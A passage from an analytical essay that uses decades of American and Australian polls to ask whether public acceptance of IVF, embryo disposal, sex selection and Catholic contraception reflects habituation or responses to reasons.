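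Deference to authority does not seem to have produced the majority in favor of IVF either. Time reported that a top Vatican official responded to the Brown pregnancy by repeating that "interference with nature is not acceptable", yet American Catholics favored the procedure by 56 percent to 32 in a Gallup poll. The federal government had also not endorsed it. The Ethics Advisory Board found IVF research ethically acceptable only the following year, as Christianity Today reported in *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979).

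### How much one healthy baby could prove

Habituation poorly explains why a majority approved of IVF in August 1978. Hardly any respondents could have met an IVF child, since the only one was in England. They had heard a great deal about her in a few weeks, but in the best experiments, repeated reading softened condemnation by only about three points out of 100. If a majority had condemned IVF before the pregnancy became news, repetition could not have reversed opinion that fast.

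Many writers think the baby herself changed people's minds about IVF. "The moment she came out so pretty and pink, IVF had proved its worth", Henig wrote in a passage that Weber quotes. A reviewer of the same book in Commonweal wrote, "It worked. End of story." On this account, people had feared what IVF would produce, and they stopped being afraid when a normal girl was born.

Whether that was a good reason depends on what they had feared. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 5 percent of American babies had some kind of birth defect. The first IVF baby therefore had about a 95 percent chance of being healthy if IVF added no risk, and about a 90 percent chance if IVF doubled the risk. By Bayes' rule, a healthy birth should multiply the odds of "no added risk" against "doubled risk" by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should have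 raised their probability of "no added risk" from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

The first healthy birth was strong evidence against the catastrophe some people feared, but almost no evidence about ordinary medical risks. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that IVF was harmless and that nine in ten IVF babies would be badly deformed. One healthy baby multiplies the odds in favor of "harmless" by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, so her confidence that IVF was harmless should rise from 50 percent to about 90 percent.

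The birth was also evidence that IVF could work. According to the documentary, Edwards and Steptoe had transferred embryos about a hundred times without success, so a skeptic could reasonably have doubted that the treatment would ever give anyone a child.

In August 1978, most people favored the procedure, and most women wanted more testing first. Those answers were more sensible than we would expect if people had simply gotten over their objections or taken the baby as proof that the procedure was safe. Some of the approval may have come from neither evidence nor familiarity. Edwards and Steptoe managed the publicity around the birth carefully, and pictures of a baby with her delighted parents make people sympathetic regardless of the statistics.

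Measuring how far the birth changed people's minds would require a poll that asked the same question shortly before it. Henig's account and the Center for Genetics and Society's claim that there was no turnaround both predict a majority in favor in August. They differ only on what Americans would have answered in June.

### Twenty years of one question in Australia

The Australian polls avoid the problem of wording because interviewers asked the same question in all 14 surveys between July 1981 and November 2001. They asked whether people approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for helping married couples who couldn't have children. Each survey reached about 1,000 people and gave them no background information.

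Australian approval of IVF was 77 percent in July 1981, soon after the first Australian births, then fell 8 points within a year. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* suggests that adverse publicity about matters such as discarding embryos may have caused the drop. If so, approval fell as Australians heard more about IVF, which is consistent with a response to objections but not with habituation. Approval later recovered, reaching 86 percent in 2001.

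In the timing test, habituation predicts that approval rose steadily as IVF spread from a handful of births to nearly two in every hundred Australian babies. The review's pooled approval figure is 74.8 percent for surveys from July 1982 to January 1997 (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 76.6) and 85.6 percent for those from October 2000 to November 2001. These figures seem to show approval staying flat for fifteen years and then rising suddenly, which would count against the habituation hypothesis.

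The pooled figures don't establish that, however, because a steady rise would produce roughly the same average as a plateau. If approval had risen in a straight line from 69 percent in 1982 to 86 percent in 2001, it would have reached about 82 percent by January 1997. Evenly spaced surveys up to that point would have averaged about 76 percent, which is inside the confidence interval for the average that the review reports. The review itself describes the increase as steady.

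A second series slightly supports the plateau. In 1981, 70 percent of Australians thought couples should be able to claim IVF on health insurance. Support for public funding was 73 percent in January 1997 and 79 percent in October 2000, so support rose 3 points in more than fifteen years and then 6 in less than four. The review also reports 64 percent for February 1992, which may be a misprint for February 1982, when one of the 14 surveys took place. I think the question of a plateau remains open, because there are so few readings and the funding system changed in 1990.

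The review attributes the long rise to frequent discussion in the media and to the growing number of IVF births. Cohort replacement could also account for much of it. In 1978, 71 percent of young Americans approved of IVF, compared with 47 percent of old Americans. If Australians were as divided by age, and if a third of the adult population turned over in twenty years, replacement alone would have raised approval by about 8 points (0.33 × 24), compared with the total rise of 9 points from 1981 to 2001. The age gap in Australia may have been smaller, because approval there was higher to begin with, but the calculation shows that approval could rise this much with few people changing their minds.

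### What doctors learned about the children

The testing that most American women wanted in 1978 took a long time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of birth defects from 5 to 10 percent, a study needs more than 400 IVF babies and at least as many other babies for comparison. The IVF babies were born only as clinics treated patients, so the public could get this safety evidence only after the practice had spread.

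Early reports on the health of IVF babies were mixed. In 1987 Paul Lancaster reported in the *Lancet* that spina bifida and a serious heart defect occurred more often than expected among Australian IVF births, though the number of cases was small. Three years later, a Medical Research Council working party described 1,581 babies born in Britain after assisted conception up to 1987. Doctors found major malformations in 2.2 percent of them in the first week of life, a rate comparable to that of the general population. But about a quarter of the deliveries were premature, against 6 percent nationally, largely because doctors transferred several embryos at once, so many women had twins or triplets.

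The most worrying result came in March 2002, when Michèle Hansen and colleagues published a study of Western Australian births in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By the age of one, 9.0 percent of 837 IVF infants had been diagnosed with a major birth defect, compared with 4.2 percent of 4,000 infants conceived naturally. In 2012 Michael Davies and colleagues reported on more than 6,000 South Australian births after assisted conception. After adjusting for the parents' age and other differences, they found no clear excess of birth defects with standard IVF, but they found an excess with a variant in which the laboratory injects a single sperm into the egg.

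Together, these studies support the belief that most IVF children are healthy, but they also indicate that these children face somewhat higher risks than other children, partly from multiple births and partly, it seems, from whatever made their parents infertile. The extreme fears of the 1970s were mistaken, as was the conclusion some may have drawn from Louise Brown's birth that there was nothing to worry about.

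Approval doesn't follow this record closely. Large majorities of Australians approved of IVF in 1981, before anyone had useful statistics about birth defects. Their approval peaked in November 2001, a few months before Hansen's paper, though no large study had reported especially reassuring results in the preceding years. Americans were overwhelmingly favorable toward IVF two decades after the paper appeared.

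That need not have been indifference to evidence. Few people read medical journals, and those who did hear of the doubled risk could reasonably go on approving. Ninety-one percent of the IVF infants had no major defect, and for many couples the alternative was to have no child at all. The 2002 paper gave no reason to withdraw approval to someone who accepted IVF because it gives infertile people children who are usually healthy. A risk of 50 percent would have been a much stronger test of that person's view.

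### The American figure in 2024

In Gallup's 2024 poll, 82 percent called IVF morally acceptable. Compared with the 60 percent figure from 1978, this suggests a rise of 22 points, but the two questions differed, so the real change could be larger or smaller.

Even if the rise is taken at face value, it would not require many people to have changed their minds. In 1978, 71 percent of people under 30 already favored IVF. If later generations had started out with the same opinion, approval would have risen by about 11 points as older Americans died. The other 11 points would need another cause, and familiarity is a serious candidate. According to The Conversation, by 2017 American women had given birth to more than a million IVF babies since 1985, and the public's response to reproductive technology had become more subdued even as the techniques became more powerful. That change is close to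 what the habituation hypothesis describes, although the births also gave people evidence about IVF.

Religion complicates the habituation account. In 1978, 51 percent of people who had been to church in the past week favored IVF, compared with 65 percent of those who had not. In 2024, 63 percent of weekly churchgoers called it morally acceptable, compared with 91 percent of people who seldom or never attended. Both groups became more favorable, but the gap between them doubled from 14 points to 28. Churchgoers have lived through the same decades of news coverage and presumably know about as many IVF children as their neighbors, so if familiarity were the main cause of acceptance, one would expect the gap to have stayed the same or narrowed. The two surveys define churchgoing differently, and weekly attenders may be a smaller and more devout group in 2024 than in 1978. But the gap could also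 have widened because many churchgoers have objections that the birth of healthy children does not answer.

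## Embryo disposal, sex selection and who may use IVF

Healthy births don't answer the objection that clinics destroy embryos. American clinics usually create several for each patient, transfer some and freeze others, and they often destroy any left over. People who had simply gotten used to IVF should also have gotten used to embryo destruction, but people who accepted IVF for reasons could still object to it, to choosing a child's sex, or to certain people becoming parents.

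### Spare embryos

In August 1978, Harris asked American women whether they would allow doctors to fertilize several eggs and discard all but the one they inserted. According to the summary reprinted by the Ethics Advisory Board, 45 percent would allow it, 40 percent would not and 14 percent were unsure. In May 2024, Gallup asked men and women about destroying frozen embryos from IVF, and 49 percent considered it morally acceptable while 43 percent thought it was wrong.

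| | 1978 (Harris, women) | 2024 (Gallup, all adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept IVF / reject it | 52% / 24% | 82% / 10% |
| Accept disposal of embryos / reject it | 45% / 40% | 49% / 43% |
| Accept IVF, among those with an opinion | 68% | 89% |
| Accept disposal, among those with an opinion | 53% | 53% |

The match between the two 53 percent figures is partly luck. Harris's margin of error was about 3 points, and The Christian Post's *Americans split on morality of destroying frozen embryos created via IVF* gives Gallup's as 4 points. Allowing only for sampling error, the true change in acceptance of disposal could be anything from a drop of about 1 point to a rise of about 9.

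The questions also differed. Harris presented discarding as a step in treatment, while Gallup asked about frozen embryos, which a couple could keep or give away instead. Harris also asked what doctors should be free to do, and people often tolerate things they think are wrong. In AP-NORC's 2024 poll, a quarter of Americans favored a law against destroying embryos, whereas 40 percent of women in 1978 would not have allowed it. Tolerance may have grown while moral verdicts stayed much the same, though AP-NORC's middle answer makes this uncertain. The polls suggest that acceptance of disposal has not kept pace with acceptance of IVF.

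That is to be expected if people respond to reasons, because the argument over disposal is about the embryo's moral status. LeRoy Walters's survey of the early literature covers both sides. The physician and ethicist Leon Kass argued that embryos are alive and develop continuously into fetuses, that clinics create them deliberately, and that their existence does not conflict with any woman's rights. Robert Edwards replied that many people already accept the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that almost certainly expels embryos. The theologian George Lobo pointed out that about half of naturally conceived embryos die within two weeks.

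Kass's point about women's rights may help explain a later result. *IVF acceptable only because public isn’t aware of human price tag*, from the British anti-abortion group SPUC, notes that 37 percent of Gallup's respondents called abortion morally wrong, while 43 percent said this about destroying embryos. The difference is small, but it makes sense if some people accept abortion because of the pregnant woman's rights, a reason that doesn't apply to a frozen embryo. Religion doesn't account for all of the unease. Among people who seldom or never attend religious services, 91 percent accepted IVF but only 55 percent accepted destroying frozen embryos.

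In *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, Australians' approval of donating spare embryos to other couples, which avoids destroying them, rose from 45 percent in 1982 to 65 percent in 1993. Disapproval was 30 percent in both years, while the undecided share fell from 25 percent to 5 percent. This fits the selectivity test well, but the review has no matching series on disposal, so we can't tell whether approval of disposal rose too.

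### The Alabama ruling and the Baptist resolution

In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under state law. Clinics in the state stopped offering IVF until legislators gave them immunity. In June, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, a large Protestant denomination, passed a resolution on IVF. According to PBS's *What you need to know about the Southern Baptists resolution on IVF*, they denounced the routine creation of surplus embryos, which clinics often destroy, and the sorting of embryos by genetic fitness or parents' preferences, but they did not condemn all IVF.

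The argument behind both events is that IVF as clinics usually practice it is wrong because it destroys embryos, and an embryo is a person. ZENIT's *One in four Americans supports abortion in all circumstances* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 39 percent of Americans said that the statement "human life begins at conception, so an embryo is a person with rights" described their views very or extremely well. But only 9 percent told Pew that IVF is morally wrong, according to Catholic Culture's *Survey assesses Americans’ views on morality* (2026). If both figures are right, at least 30 percent of Americans believe that an embryo is a person but don't say that IVF is morally wrong.

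In Gallup's 2024 poll, 82% of respondents said IVF is acceptable and 43% said destroying frozen embryos is wrong, so at least 25% must have said both. They had heard about the destruction in the same interview, which counts against SPUC's view that the public approves of IVF only because people don't know how many embryos clinics destroy. Ignorance may still explain some people's approval.

These answers can be consistent, because a couple can use IVF without destroying any embryos. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that Zachary Sahadak, a delegate in the Baptist debate, said he could not see IVF as "inherently wicked". He had one son through IVF and another on the way, and he intended to have all ten of his remaining embryos born into a Christian family. Opposing a ban on IVF is harder to reconcile with supporting laws that declare that life begins at fertilization, because such laws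 can shut clinics down, as happened in Alabama. In a 2024 survey reported in Cromer's *Embryo Personhood's IVF Problem*, most white evangelical Protestants held both positions.

It is hard to tell whether the events of 2024 changed anyone's mind. Gallup did not ask about IVF until three months after the ruling, and its May 2026 list of twenty behaviors, in *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, included neither IVF nor the destruction of embryos. The best available comparison is between two Pew surveys, in which 12 percent called IVF morally wrong in 2013 and 9 percent in 2026. If the ruling and the resolution had persuaded many people that IVF is wrong, the later figure should have been higher. But the surveys are thirteen years apart, so an earlier fall could hide a small recent rise.

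A broad change in mood is a likelier explanation for Gallup's 2026 results than growing concern about embryos. The share of Americans who call abortion morally acceptable fell from 54 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, and independents' acceptance of research on embryonic stem cells fell by nine points in the past year. But acceptance of gambling and of cloning animals also fell, to record lows, and an argument about embryos would not turn people against gambling.

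### Sex selection

Clinics can test embryos and transfer only those of a chosen sex. Australia has prohibited this since 2004 except for medical reasons, such as avoiding a serious disease that affects mainly boys. In *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*, Kippen, Gray and Evans (2018) compared two rounds of a national postal survey, with 2,781 respondents in 2007 and 1,267 in 2016. Respondents in both rounds said whether they approved of using IVF to avoid having a child of a certain sex.

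The share who strongly disapproved rose from 31 percent to 40 percent. About two-thirds disapproved to some degree in both years, so opposition mainly became more intense. Approval rose from 6 percent to 9 percent, which was within sampling error. Strong disapproval of abortion for sex selection rose too, from 44 percent to 55 percent.

Kippen and colleagues report that few Australian respondents disapproved of using IVF or abortion for purposes other than sex selection, such as avoiding a physical disability, and that this had changed little. In 2016, 58 percent thought sex selection through IVF should be legal for medical reasons, but only 19 percent would allow it for a third child when the first two were of the same sex, and 12 percent would allow it whatever the reason. The laboratory procedure is the same in each case, so the difference in support came from the parents' purpose.

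The survey also asked about an imaginary pill that would guarantee a boy or a girl. In both years, more than 70 percent said it should not be legal, and only 8 percent said they would take it. The pill would involve no laboratory and no discarded embryos, so most of these people must have objected to choosing a child's sex or to its consequences, such as a surplus of boys. Some may have worried about the pill's safety. The question allowed only yes, no or don't know, so it could not have shown whether opposition became more intense.

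The age and education of those who objected most are especially hard to explain by habituation. With other characteristics held equal, the regression model's predicted rate of strong disapproval was 47 percent among people aged 17 to 34 and 34 percent among those over 65. The rate was 54 percent for university graduates and 39 percent for people who had left school before Year 10. Young Australians had grown up with IVF, and in 1978 young and educated Americans had been the most favorable toward it. Kippen and colleagues suggest that young and educated people may see sex selection as imposing gender stereotypes. That would be a reason for objecting, but the survey did not ask people to explain their answers.

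Younger adults replacing older ones probably explains little of the 9-point rise in strong disapproval. If about 15 percent of adults turned over in nine years, a 13-point difference between young and old would add only about 2 points. The ban itself may also have contributed, since people tend to view a rule more favorably because it exists, and some may have come to think that sex selection is wrong because the authorities forbid it. The response rate also fell from 42 to 25 percent, so people with strong opinions may have made up more of the second sample, although the researchers think this unlikely in such a broad survey.

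### Married couples, single women and lesbians

In Harris's 1978 survey, 85 percent of the women would make IVF available to infertile married couples, but only 21 percent would offer it to unmarried couples living together. For single women, the figure was 22 percent if they were unable to have children and 12 percent if they were able to. Only 11 percent would offer it to "lesbians or homosexuals". Most of the women who endorsed IVF for married couples but rejected it for single women evidently objected to the prospective parents, since the technique was equally unfamiliar in both cases.

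Gallup's 82 percent in 2024 is for IVF in general, so it doesn't measure how far these restrictions have weakened. The Australian polls are more useful because they include repeated questions about donor sperm. In 1993, 18 percent approved of single women using it if they paid the costs, and 7 percent approved of lesbians using it. By October 2000, approval had risen to 38 percent for single women and 31 percent for lesbians. The 24-point rise for lesbians in seven years is far larger than the rise in approval of IVF for married couples over twenty years.

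The obvious explanation is that people's views of single and lesbian women have changed. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 62 percent of Americans called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, and 58 percent said the same about having a baby outside marriage. Someone who accepts both no longer has the main reason to deny these women IVF. This explanation can be tested, because acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell by at least six points between 2025 and 2026. If people's views of the parents determine whom they would allow to use IVF, support for treating single women should have fallen too.

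This explanation suggests that growing familiarity with the medical technique was not the main cause, but it doesn't settle whether people followed reasons. Australians who came to accept lesbian mothers may have learned that these mothers' children were doing well, or may just have gotten used to such families.

Australian polls on surrogacy, in which a woman carries a baby for a couple, offer a clearer comparison. In 1982, 32 percent approved when pollsters did not mention payment. In 1993, 53 percent approved if the surrogate was unpaid, but only 30 percent approved of commercial surrogacy. After eleven more years to get used to the idea, Australians were more approving only of the unpaid version. The medical procedure was the same in both versions, though asking about both in one survey may have exaggerated the contrast.

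### Practices people seldom see

People get used to a practice only if they encounter it, and the public rarely encounters some of these practices. Clinics discard embryos out of sight. In the year before the Australian ban, only 90 of the more than 300,000 babies born in Australia and New Zealand came from embryos that clinics had tested genetically, mostly for disease. Opposition might have faded if people had encountered these practices as often as they encountered IVF.

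A ban can therefore keep a practice unpopular by keeping it unfamiliar. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council imposed its ban in 2004 "pending further community discussion", and in 2017 it said society's readiness to accept the practice was relevant to the decision. If people accept what they are used to, the ban itself made that readiness less likely.

A lack of exposure could explain why opposition to sex selection did not fall, but not why it hardened. Americans also disapproved of sex selection, though the United States had no comparable ban. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Americans Support Most Uses of Reproductive Genetic Testing* (2005) reports that most Americans approved of genetic testing for disease but thought it wrong to use it to choose a child's sex. Such testing had relatively little oversight there at the time, though few respondents are likely to have known anyone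 who had used it for sex selection.

Genetic testing during pregnancy was much more visible. Eleanor Singer and her colleagues at the University of Michigan began surveying Americans about genetic testing in 1990, expecting acceptance to grow as the tests spread and the media reported on them. The University Record's *Public knows no more about genetics than in 1990, study shows* compares their survey of 1,006 people that year with one of 1,824 people in 2000. A decade of publicity had increased people's exposure to genetic testing, but they knew no more about it and were no more eager to use it. About two-thirds wanted prenatal testing in both years. However, reading about a test is weaker exposure than having one, and wanting a test is different from judging it morally acceptable.

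The objection about exposure is strongest for embryo disposal. SPUC also says that the public seldom sees what happens to spare embryos, but expects people to become less accepting once they do. The best people to study would be patients with embryos in storage, who have to decide what happens to the embryos. Researchers could ask these patients before treatment, and again several years later, what they think of discarding embryos. Growing acceptance would be some evidence for habituation, but many of these patients would also have a personal interest in finding the practice acceptable.

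## Contraception among American Catholics

Most married couples know contraception from their own lives, unlike embryo disposal. In July 1968 Pope Paul VI condemned contraception and gave his reasons in an encyclical, a public letter that sets out church teaching. By the mid-1970s, more than four in five American Catholics approved of contraception anyway. Because both sides published their reasons, we can ask whether Catholics were answering the pope's argument or had just gotten used to contraception.

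### The pope's argument and the commission's

Pope John XXIII set up a commission on birth control in 1963. His successor enlarged it, and its members included married couples as well as theologians and other experts. By June 1966 most of the theologians wanted the church to permit contraception within marriage. Catholics for Choice, a group that campaigns against the church's ban, reports in *Humanae Vitae* that the commission's bishops voted nine to three for change, with three abstaining.

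Two years later the pope sided with the minority. Paul VI (1968), in *Humanae Vitae*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Sex between husband and wife has two meanings: it unites the couple, and it makes them capable of creating new life.
2. God joined these two meanings, and people may not separate them on their own initiative.
3. Every act of married sex must therefore keep its natural relation to procreation.
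4. A couple who use contraception deliberately remove that relation.
5. Contraception is therefore wrong in itself, and no good purpose can justify it.

The church already allowed the rhythm method, in which couples avoid pregnancy by having sex only on infertile days. Paul VI granted that these couples have the same aim as couples who use contraceptives, but he wrote that the rhythm method uses a capacity nature gave couples, while contraceptives obstruct a natural process.

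He also predicted that contraception would make infidelity easier and that governments might impose it. He warned that a man who grew accustomed to it might lose respect for his wife and come to treat her as an instrument of his desires. This last prediction is about habituation, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he thought contraception was wrong whatever its effects.

In *Pontifical Commission on Birth Control*, the report that most of the theologians supported, Fuchs, Sigmond and colleagues (1966) rejected the third premise. They held that the morality of married sex depends on whether the couple's life together is generous and open to children, not on "the direct fecundity of each and every particular act". On this view, parents who use contraception to help them raise the children they have may be acting rightly, while a couple who avoid children out of selfishness are acting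 wrongly even if they use only the rhythm method. They argued that it is natural for human beings to use intelligence to control physical nature, and pointed out that the church had already let couples deliberately separate sex from reproduction by allowing the rhythm method. They still ruled out abortion and, in general, sterilization.

The main question is whether each sexual act must be open to children or only the marriage as a whole. Paul VI replied to the commission that a good marriage cannot justify an act that is wrong in itself. That is true, but it counts against contraception only if contraception is wrong in itself, which the commission's majority denied.

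In the minority report of the Papal Commission, the theologians who opposed change admitted that they could not prove their case by reason alone. If they had "clear and cogent" arguments of that kind, they wrote, the commission would have been unnecessary. Their main argument was that the church had always taught that contraception was gravely wrong and could not have erred for centuries on something so important to salvation. A commentator in *The Documents of the Papal Commission on Birth Control* replied that if the church had forcefully taught an error, people ought to know that such a thing could happen. The Vatican's spokesman told reporters that the encyclical was not infallible, according to Christianity Today's *Pope Faces Birth Control Crisis*.

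The case for the ban therefore depended largely on trust in the church. Catholics who lost that trust lost their main reason for accepting the ban, even if nobody had refuted the pope's premises.

### Three questions in the polls

Pollsters have asked Catholics whether contraception is wrong, whether the church should permit it, and who should decide. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't settle their answers to the others. Someone who thinks contraception is wrong might still believe that each couple must decide for themselves, while someone who thinks it harmless might want the church to keep its rule for fear that a reversal would weaken its authority.

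Many of the main figures come from *Humanae Vitae* (Curran, 2018). Charles Curran is a theologian who organized public dissent from the encyclical of the same name in 1968, and the Vatican later declared him unfit to teach Catholic theology. His approval figures come from two national surveys by the sociologist Andrew Greeley and his colleagues, in 1963 and 1974 (Curran dates the second to 1973). *Decades of surveys show American Catholics' moral independence* (2025), by Paul Perl, one of the researchers behind a long series of surveys of Catholics, gives earlier figures and some other results. The remaining results come from *A Half Century of Defiance* (Conscience), *U.S. Laity Would Welcome Changes* (The Press, 1967) and *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (Pew Research Center, 2025).

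| Question | Year | American Catholics' answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | 1953 | About 60% agreed with the ban | Perl |
| | About 1963 | About 50% agreed with the ban | Perl |
| | 1963 | 45% approved of contraception for married couples | Curran |
| | 1974 | 83% approved of contraception | Curran |
| Should the church permit it? | 1965 (Harris) | 52% yes, 15% no, 33% unsure | Conscience |
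| | 1967 (Newsweek) | 70% wanted the church to change its position | The Press |
| | 2025 | 84% yes, 15% no | Pew Research Center |
| Who should decide? | 1987 | 62% individuals | Curran |
| | 2011 | 66% individuals, 22% individuals and church leaders together, 10% church leaders | Curran |

In about 1963, half of American Catholics agreed with the church's ban on contraception, but two years later, in a Harris poll, only 15 percent said the church should keep it. Some had probably changed their minds, and others may have accepted the rule while hoping the church would lift it.

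Firm opposition to permitting contraception was as small among American Catholics in 1965 as in 2025, when it stood at 15 percent. But a third were unsure in 1965, while nearly everyone who isn't opposed now favors permission. Part of this change may come from the 2025 survey's format, since Pew Research Center offered only yes or no as answers. Pew also asked about "birth control" without saying which kind, and the church already allows natural methods.

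Regular churchgoers' answers show that whether contraception is wrong and whether the church should allow it are different questions. A writer for Catholic World Report, who defends the ban, cites a 2016 Pew study in which only 13 percent of weekly Mass-goers thought contraception wrong. In 2025, 72 percent of weekly Mass-goers said the church should allow birth control, so more than a quarter did not. Unless opinion hardened in between, some of them see nothing wrong with contraception but don't want the church to allow it.

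Answers about who should decide have changed least. The share saying individuals should decide was 62 percent in 1987, fell to 57 percent in 1993 and had reached 66 percent by 2011. Dillon (2018), in *What do we know about how Catholics inform their consciences?*, reports the same share for the 2017 survey. She also reports that almost nine in ten Catholics think a person can be a good Catholic without following the teaching on contraception. Some of them may still disapprove of contraception, since people can think that a good Catholic sometimes does wrong.

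### Changed minds or new Catholics

Cohort replacement could explain much of the rise in support for IVF, but it cannot alone explain the 38-point rise in approval of contraception over eleven years. If a fifth of adult Catholics in 1974 had come of age since 1963, replacement would have added only 20 points even if all of them approved and everyone they replaced had disapproved. With a more realistic gap of 40 points between the two groups, it would have added 8. At least 18 points, and more likely about 30, must then have come from adults who changed their minds.

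People leaving the church don't explain it either. Greeley and his colleagues thought the encyclical had caused "massive apostasy". The historian Leslie Tentler, writing in Commonweal, thinks only a handful left as a direct result. If many did leave over the ban, they presumably approved of contraception, so their departure would have lowered approval among the remaining Catholics.

The speed of this decline is surprising because Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found that cohort replacement matters more for topics that are hard to discuss. But contraception became much easier to discuss during these years. According to Curran, many married Catholics used it before the encyclical, although people didn't commonly talk about it in public. Theologians, bishops and newspapers then argued about it openly. Agreement with the ban fell by about 10 points in the decade before 1963 and by more than 30 in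 the decade after. We would expect a steadier decline from habituation alone, although the open argument also brought far more publicity.

### What could have changed their minds

The commission's reasoning became public on April 19, 1967, when the National Catholic Reporter ran a front-page article on the commission's leaked texts. Newsweek had published its poll a month earlier, so the leaked report can't have persuaded the seven in ten Catholics who wanted a change.

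Many may have arrived at a similar view on their own. Perl says the limited survey data suggest that Catholics increasingly saw pleasure as a legitimate purpose of married sex, even apart from conception. Anyone who believes that has some reason to doubt the pope's second premise. But people may also have accepted contraception first and adopted this belief afterward to justify it.

Catholics distinguished contraception from abortion, as the commission's theologians had. In the Newsweek poll, 59 percent supported the church's stand against abortion, although the same share would have allowed an abortion for a mother of young children whose life was in danger. A general loosening of sexual morals would not explain why most Catholics wanted to change one rule and keep the other.

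Married experience is a plausible cause, and it seems to have influenced the commission too. Catholic Answers' *Church and Contraception*, an account by defenders of the ban, reports that many of the theologians were moved by stories of Catholics who felt the ban had harmed their marriages. Couples who tried the rhythm method learned how well it worked and how long periods of abstinence affected them, which gave them evidence about whether the rule was bearable that few celibate theologians could get firsthand. Earlier fertility surveys had also found that Catholic women became more likely to break the rule as they got older. But older wives often had all the children they wanted, which gave them a stronger personal interest in finding contraception acceptable.

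The pill, which American doctors could prescribe as a contraceptive from 1960, gave theologians a reason to reconsider contraception. A condom interferes with the sexual act, whereas the pill leaves it unchanged. The minority report of the Papal Commission describes how some theologians first accepted the pill, then sterilization in special cases, and then, in many cases, methods that interfere with the act itself. If lay Catholics had accepted the pill because it leaves the act unchanged, they should have gone on rejecting condoms. But the 83 percent in 1974 approved of artificial contraception in general, and in a 2018 poll reported by Conscience, a magazine critical of the ban, 67 percent disagreed with a ban covering both pills and condoms. The pill may have helped start the change, but Catholics came to accept other methods too.

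Many Catholics expected the church to change its rule. In July 1965 Gallup found that two-thirds of Catholics knew the church opposed birth control, and that 61 percent of this group thought it would eventually approve. Of those who expected approval, 55 percent thought it would come within five years. A couple who expected this could have regarded the rule as temporary and started using contraception early. But if Catholics' acceptance of contraception had depended on the church's permission, it should have fallen when the pope refused, and it was far higher in 1974 than in 1963. Expecting approval may have sped up the change in the mid-1960s, but it doesn't explain why acceptance survived the refusal.

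### Did Catholics stop trusting their bishops first?

The order of events suggests that disagreement over contraception weakened trust in the hierarchy more than distrust caused the disagreement. Most Catholics wanted the rule changed before the encyclical appeared. Tentler writes in Commonweal that the encyclical prompted couples who were already disobeying to think hard about church authority, and that most soon decided to follow their own consciences on contraception. Most American Catholics also favored IVF in 1978 despite the Vatican's opposition.

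The sexual abuse scandal, which became widely known in 2002, offers a test of whether distrust of bishops leads Catholics to reject their moral teaching. If it does, deference should have fallen afterward. Perl found no clear evidence of a long-term effect, although nearly all the church leaders his team interviewed believed there had been one. The share of Catholics who would leave decisions about contraception to individuals was 62 percent in 1999 and 61 percent in 2005. However, the researchers switched from telephone interviews to a web panel between those two surveys, which weakens the comparison. Deference on contraception was also already low before the scandal, so it had little room to fall.

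Pew Research Center found that 72 percent of Catholics who take part in church life every week think the church should allow birth control, but only 41 percent think it should allow women to become priests. These Catholics presumably trust the church more than most do. Between 2024 and 2025, support among all Catholics fell by 5 points for women priests and 6 points for married priests, but stayed about the same for allowing birth control. Catholics don't seem to accept contraception just because they want to defy the church.

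A person can also have good reasons to stop trusting an authority on one subject. Catholics in 1968 knew that the pope had overruled most of his own commission, and more than 600 scholars eventually signed the statement of dissent Curran had helped write. Someone untrained in theology could reasonably conclude that the matter was less certain than the bishops claimed. This differs from rejecting a teaching on contraception because of a scandal about something else.

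### Whether use came before approval

If couples started using contraception while they thought it wrong, and later approved of it because they were used to it, that would support the habituation hypothesis. The surveys can't establish that use came before approval. Tentler writes in Commonweal that by July 1968 most Catholic couples of childbearing age were using methods the Church forbade. The 45 percent who approved in 1963 included older and unmarried people, so the two figures describe different groups.

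In the Newsweek poll, one Catholic in three reported using the pill or a mechanical contraceptive, while seven in ten wanted the church to change its position. At least 37 percent therefore wanted reform but were using neither at the time. Some of them had probably used contraception before or were too old to need it, but the majority for reform can't have consisted only of current users looking for an excuse.

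Many couples may still have used contraception before they approved of it. Before the encyclical, Catholics had already begun going to confession less often, and Tentler links this decline largely to contraception. Some probably stayed away because they thought they were sinning and did not intend to stop. Others may have seen no sin to confess and wanted to avoid an argument with the priest. The first group used contraception before approving of it, while the second already approved. Both would have gone to confession less, so the decline alone does not show whether use or approval came first.

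Contraceptive use also kept spreading after the pope had given his reasons. In a 1970 study cited by Tentler, 78 percent of Catholic wives aged 20 to 24 were limiting their families by means other than abstinence or the rhythm method. These women had lived with contraception for less time than their mothers had, so it is hard to attribute their behavior to years of getting used to it. They may, however, have had weaker objections to begin with.

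### An encyclical that few Catholics have heard of

In the 2018 poll, only 29 percent of American Catholics said they had heard of *Humanae Vitae*, and 14 percent knew that it was about birth control. Since 67 percent disagreed with the ban, at least 53 percent disagreed with it without knowing what the encyclical was about. Some may have heard its argument elsewhere, for instance in a marriage preparation course, but most are unlikely to have considered the pope's premises and found one false.

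That doesn't make their verdict unreasonable. A mother who wants to space her pregnancies for her health has a reason to use contraception, whether or not she has read a papal document. But she may know nothing of the case against it, so her approval could fall short of endorsement.

Few Catholics look for those arguments. Dillon reports that when making an important moral decision, 3 percent always consult papal statements, while 40 percent always pray or meditate and 37 percent always talk to close family. More than 80 percent rarely or never turn to papal encyclicals. In the 2018 poll, 84 percent thought it was common for Catholics to use contraception. Younger Catholics have grown up with parents who used it and friends who take it for granted, so familiarity may well keep acceptance high even if it did not produce the change of the 1960s.

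The commission came closer to a test of endorsement. Its members studied the arguments for several years, heard from married couples and knew what the church had always taught, and most of the theologians came to favor change. The pope's choice of members could have affected the result, and moving stories can mislead people. Still, the majority reached much the same conclusion after long study as people who had hardly examined the question.

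### Whether lay rejection is evidence against the teaching

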